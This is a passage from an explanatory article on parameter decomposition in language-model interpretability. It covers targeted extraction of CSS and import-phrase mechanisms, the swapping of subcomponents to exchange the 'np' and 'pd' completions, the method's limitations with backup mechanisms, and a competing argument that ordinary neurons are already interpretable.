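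- On the chosen inputs, the adversary may remove Δ, so the subcomponents have to produce the output by themselves.
- On general text, Δ always stays at full strength, while the importance loss still penalises any subcomponent in use.

Mechanisms that the model uses only on general text therefore end up in Δ, where they incur no penalty. In the toy network with 50 neurons and 100 features, the method recovered exactly the three mechanisms for three chosen features, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

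Vigouroux and Sharkey then extracted the parts of the four-layer language model that it uses to process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but its performance collapsed on every other language they tried. The original model used one subcomponent on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing it made the model worse at CSS and didn't affect its performance on other languages.

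Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. The model had memorised "np" and "pd", the short names under which programmers usually import the Python libraries numpy and pandas. Removing the subcomponents specific to these phrases erased the two completions with almost no effect on other text.

They then swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. As they had predicted, the model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit, because the training only tests removing parts, not rewiring them, and because these were the only two pairs they tried. They acknowledge, however, that short memorised phrases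 are an easy case.

The savings come with two limitations. The method finds only the part of a mechanism that the chosen inputs use, and it can merge mechanisms that always occur together in those inputs. On the two import phrases, it found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition has 1,708 in use.

The method can also miss backups. If two attention layers each copy the same token and either is enough, the importance loss favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Removing the visible copy to erase a fact would then leave the fact intact. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model of this kind, and the method missed many of the backups. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, and note that nobody has solved it for full decompositions either.

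### Scale and rival units

In their post, Bushnaq and colleagues called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Vigouroux and Sharkey were more cautious, writing in mid-2026 that the four-layer model was the largest anyone had fully decomposed and that reaching the leading language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Their work is also the closest to a replication, though Sharkey co-wrote both papers.

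A reader of the post thought the approach depended on each component mattering for only a few tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find components that nearly every token uses, such as the previous-token pair, but conceded that it would have difficulty separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. Sharkey had accepted the same limit for modular addition. It is unknown how often the limit applies in large models.

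A more basic challenge came from within Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that the ordinary neurons of MLP layers are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. According to the essay, ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in an image classifier's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in InceptionV1.

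Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and argues mainly against decompositions such as sparse autoencoders. But if the hypothesis is right, researchers may not need to train any decomposition, including a decomposition of the weights, before they study an MLP layer. Attention heads are different because VPD's clearest results there concern behaviour that several heads share and no single neuron represents.
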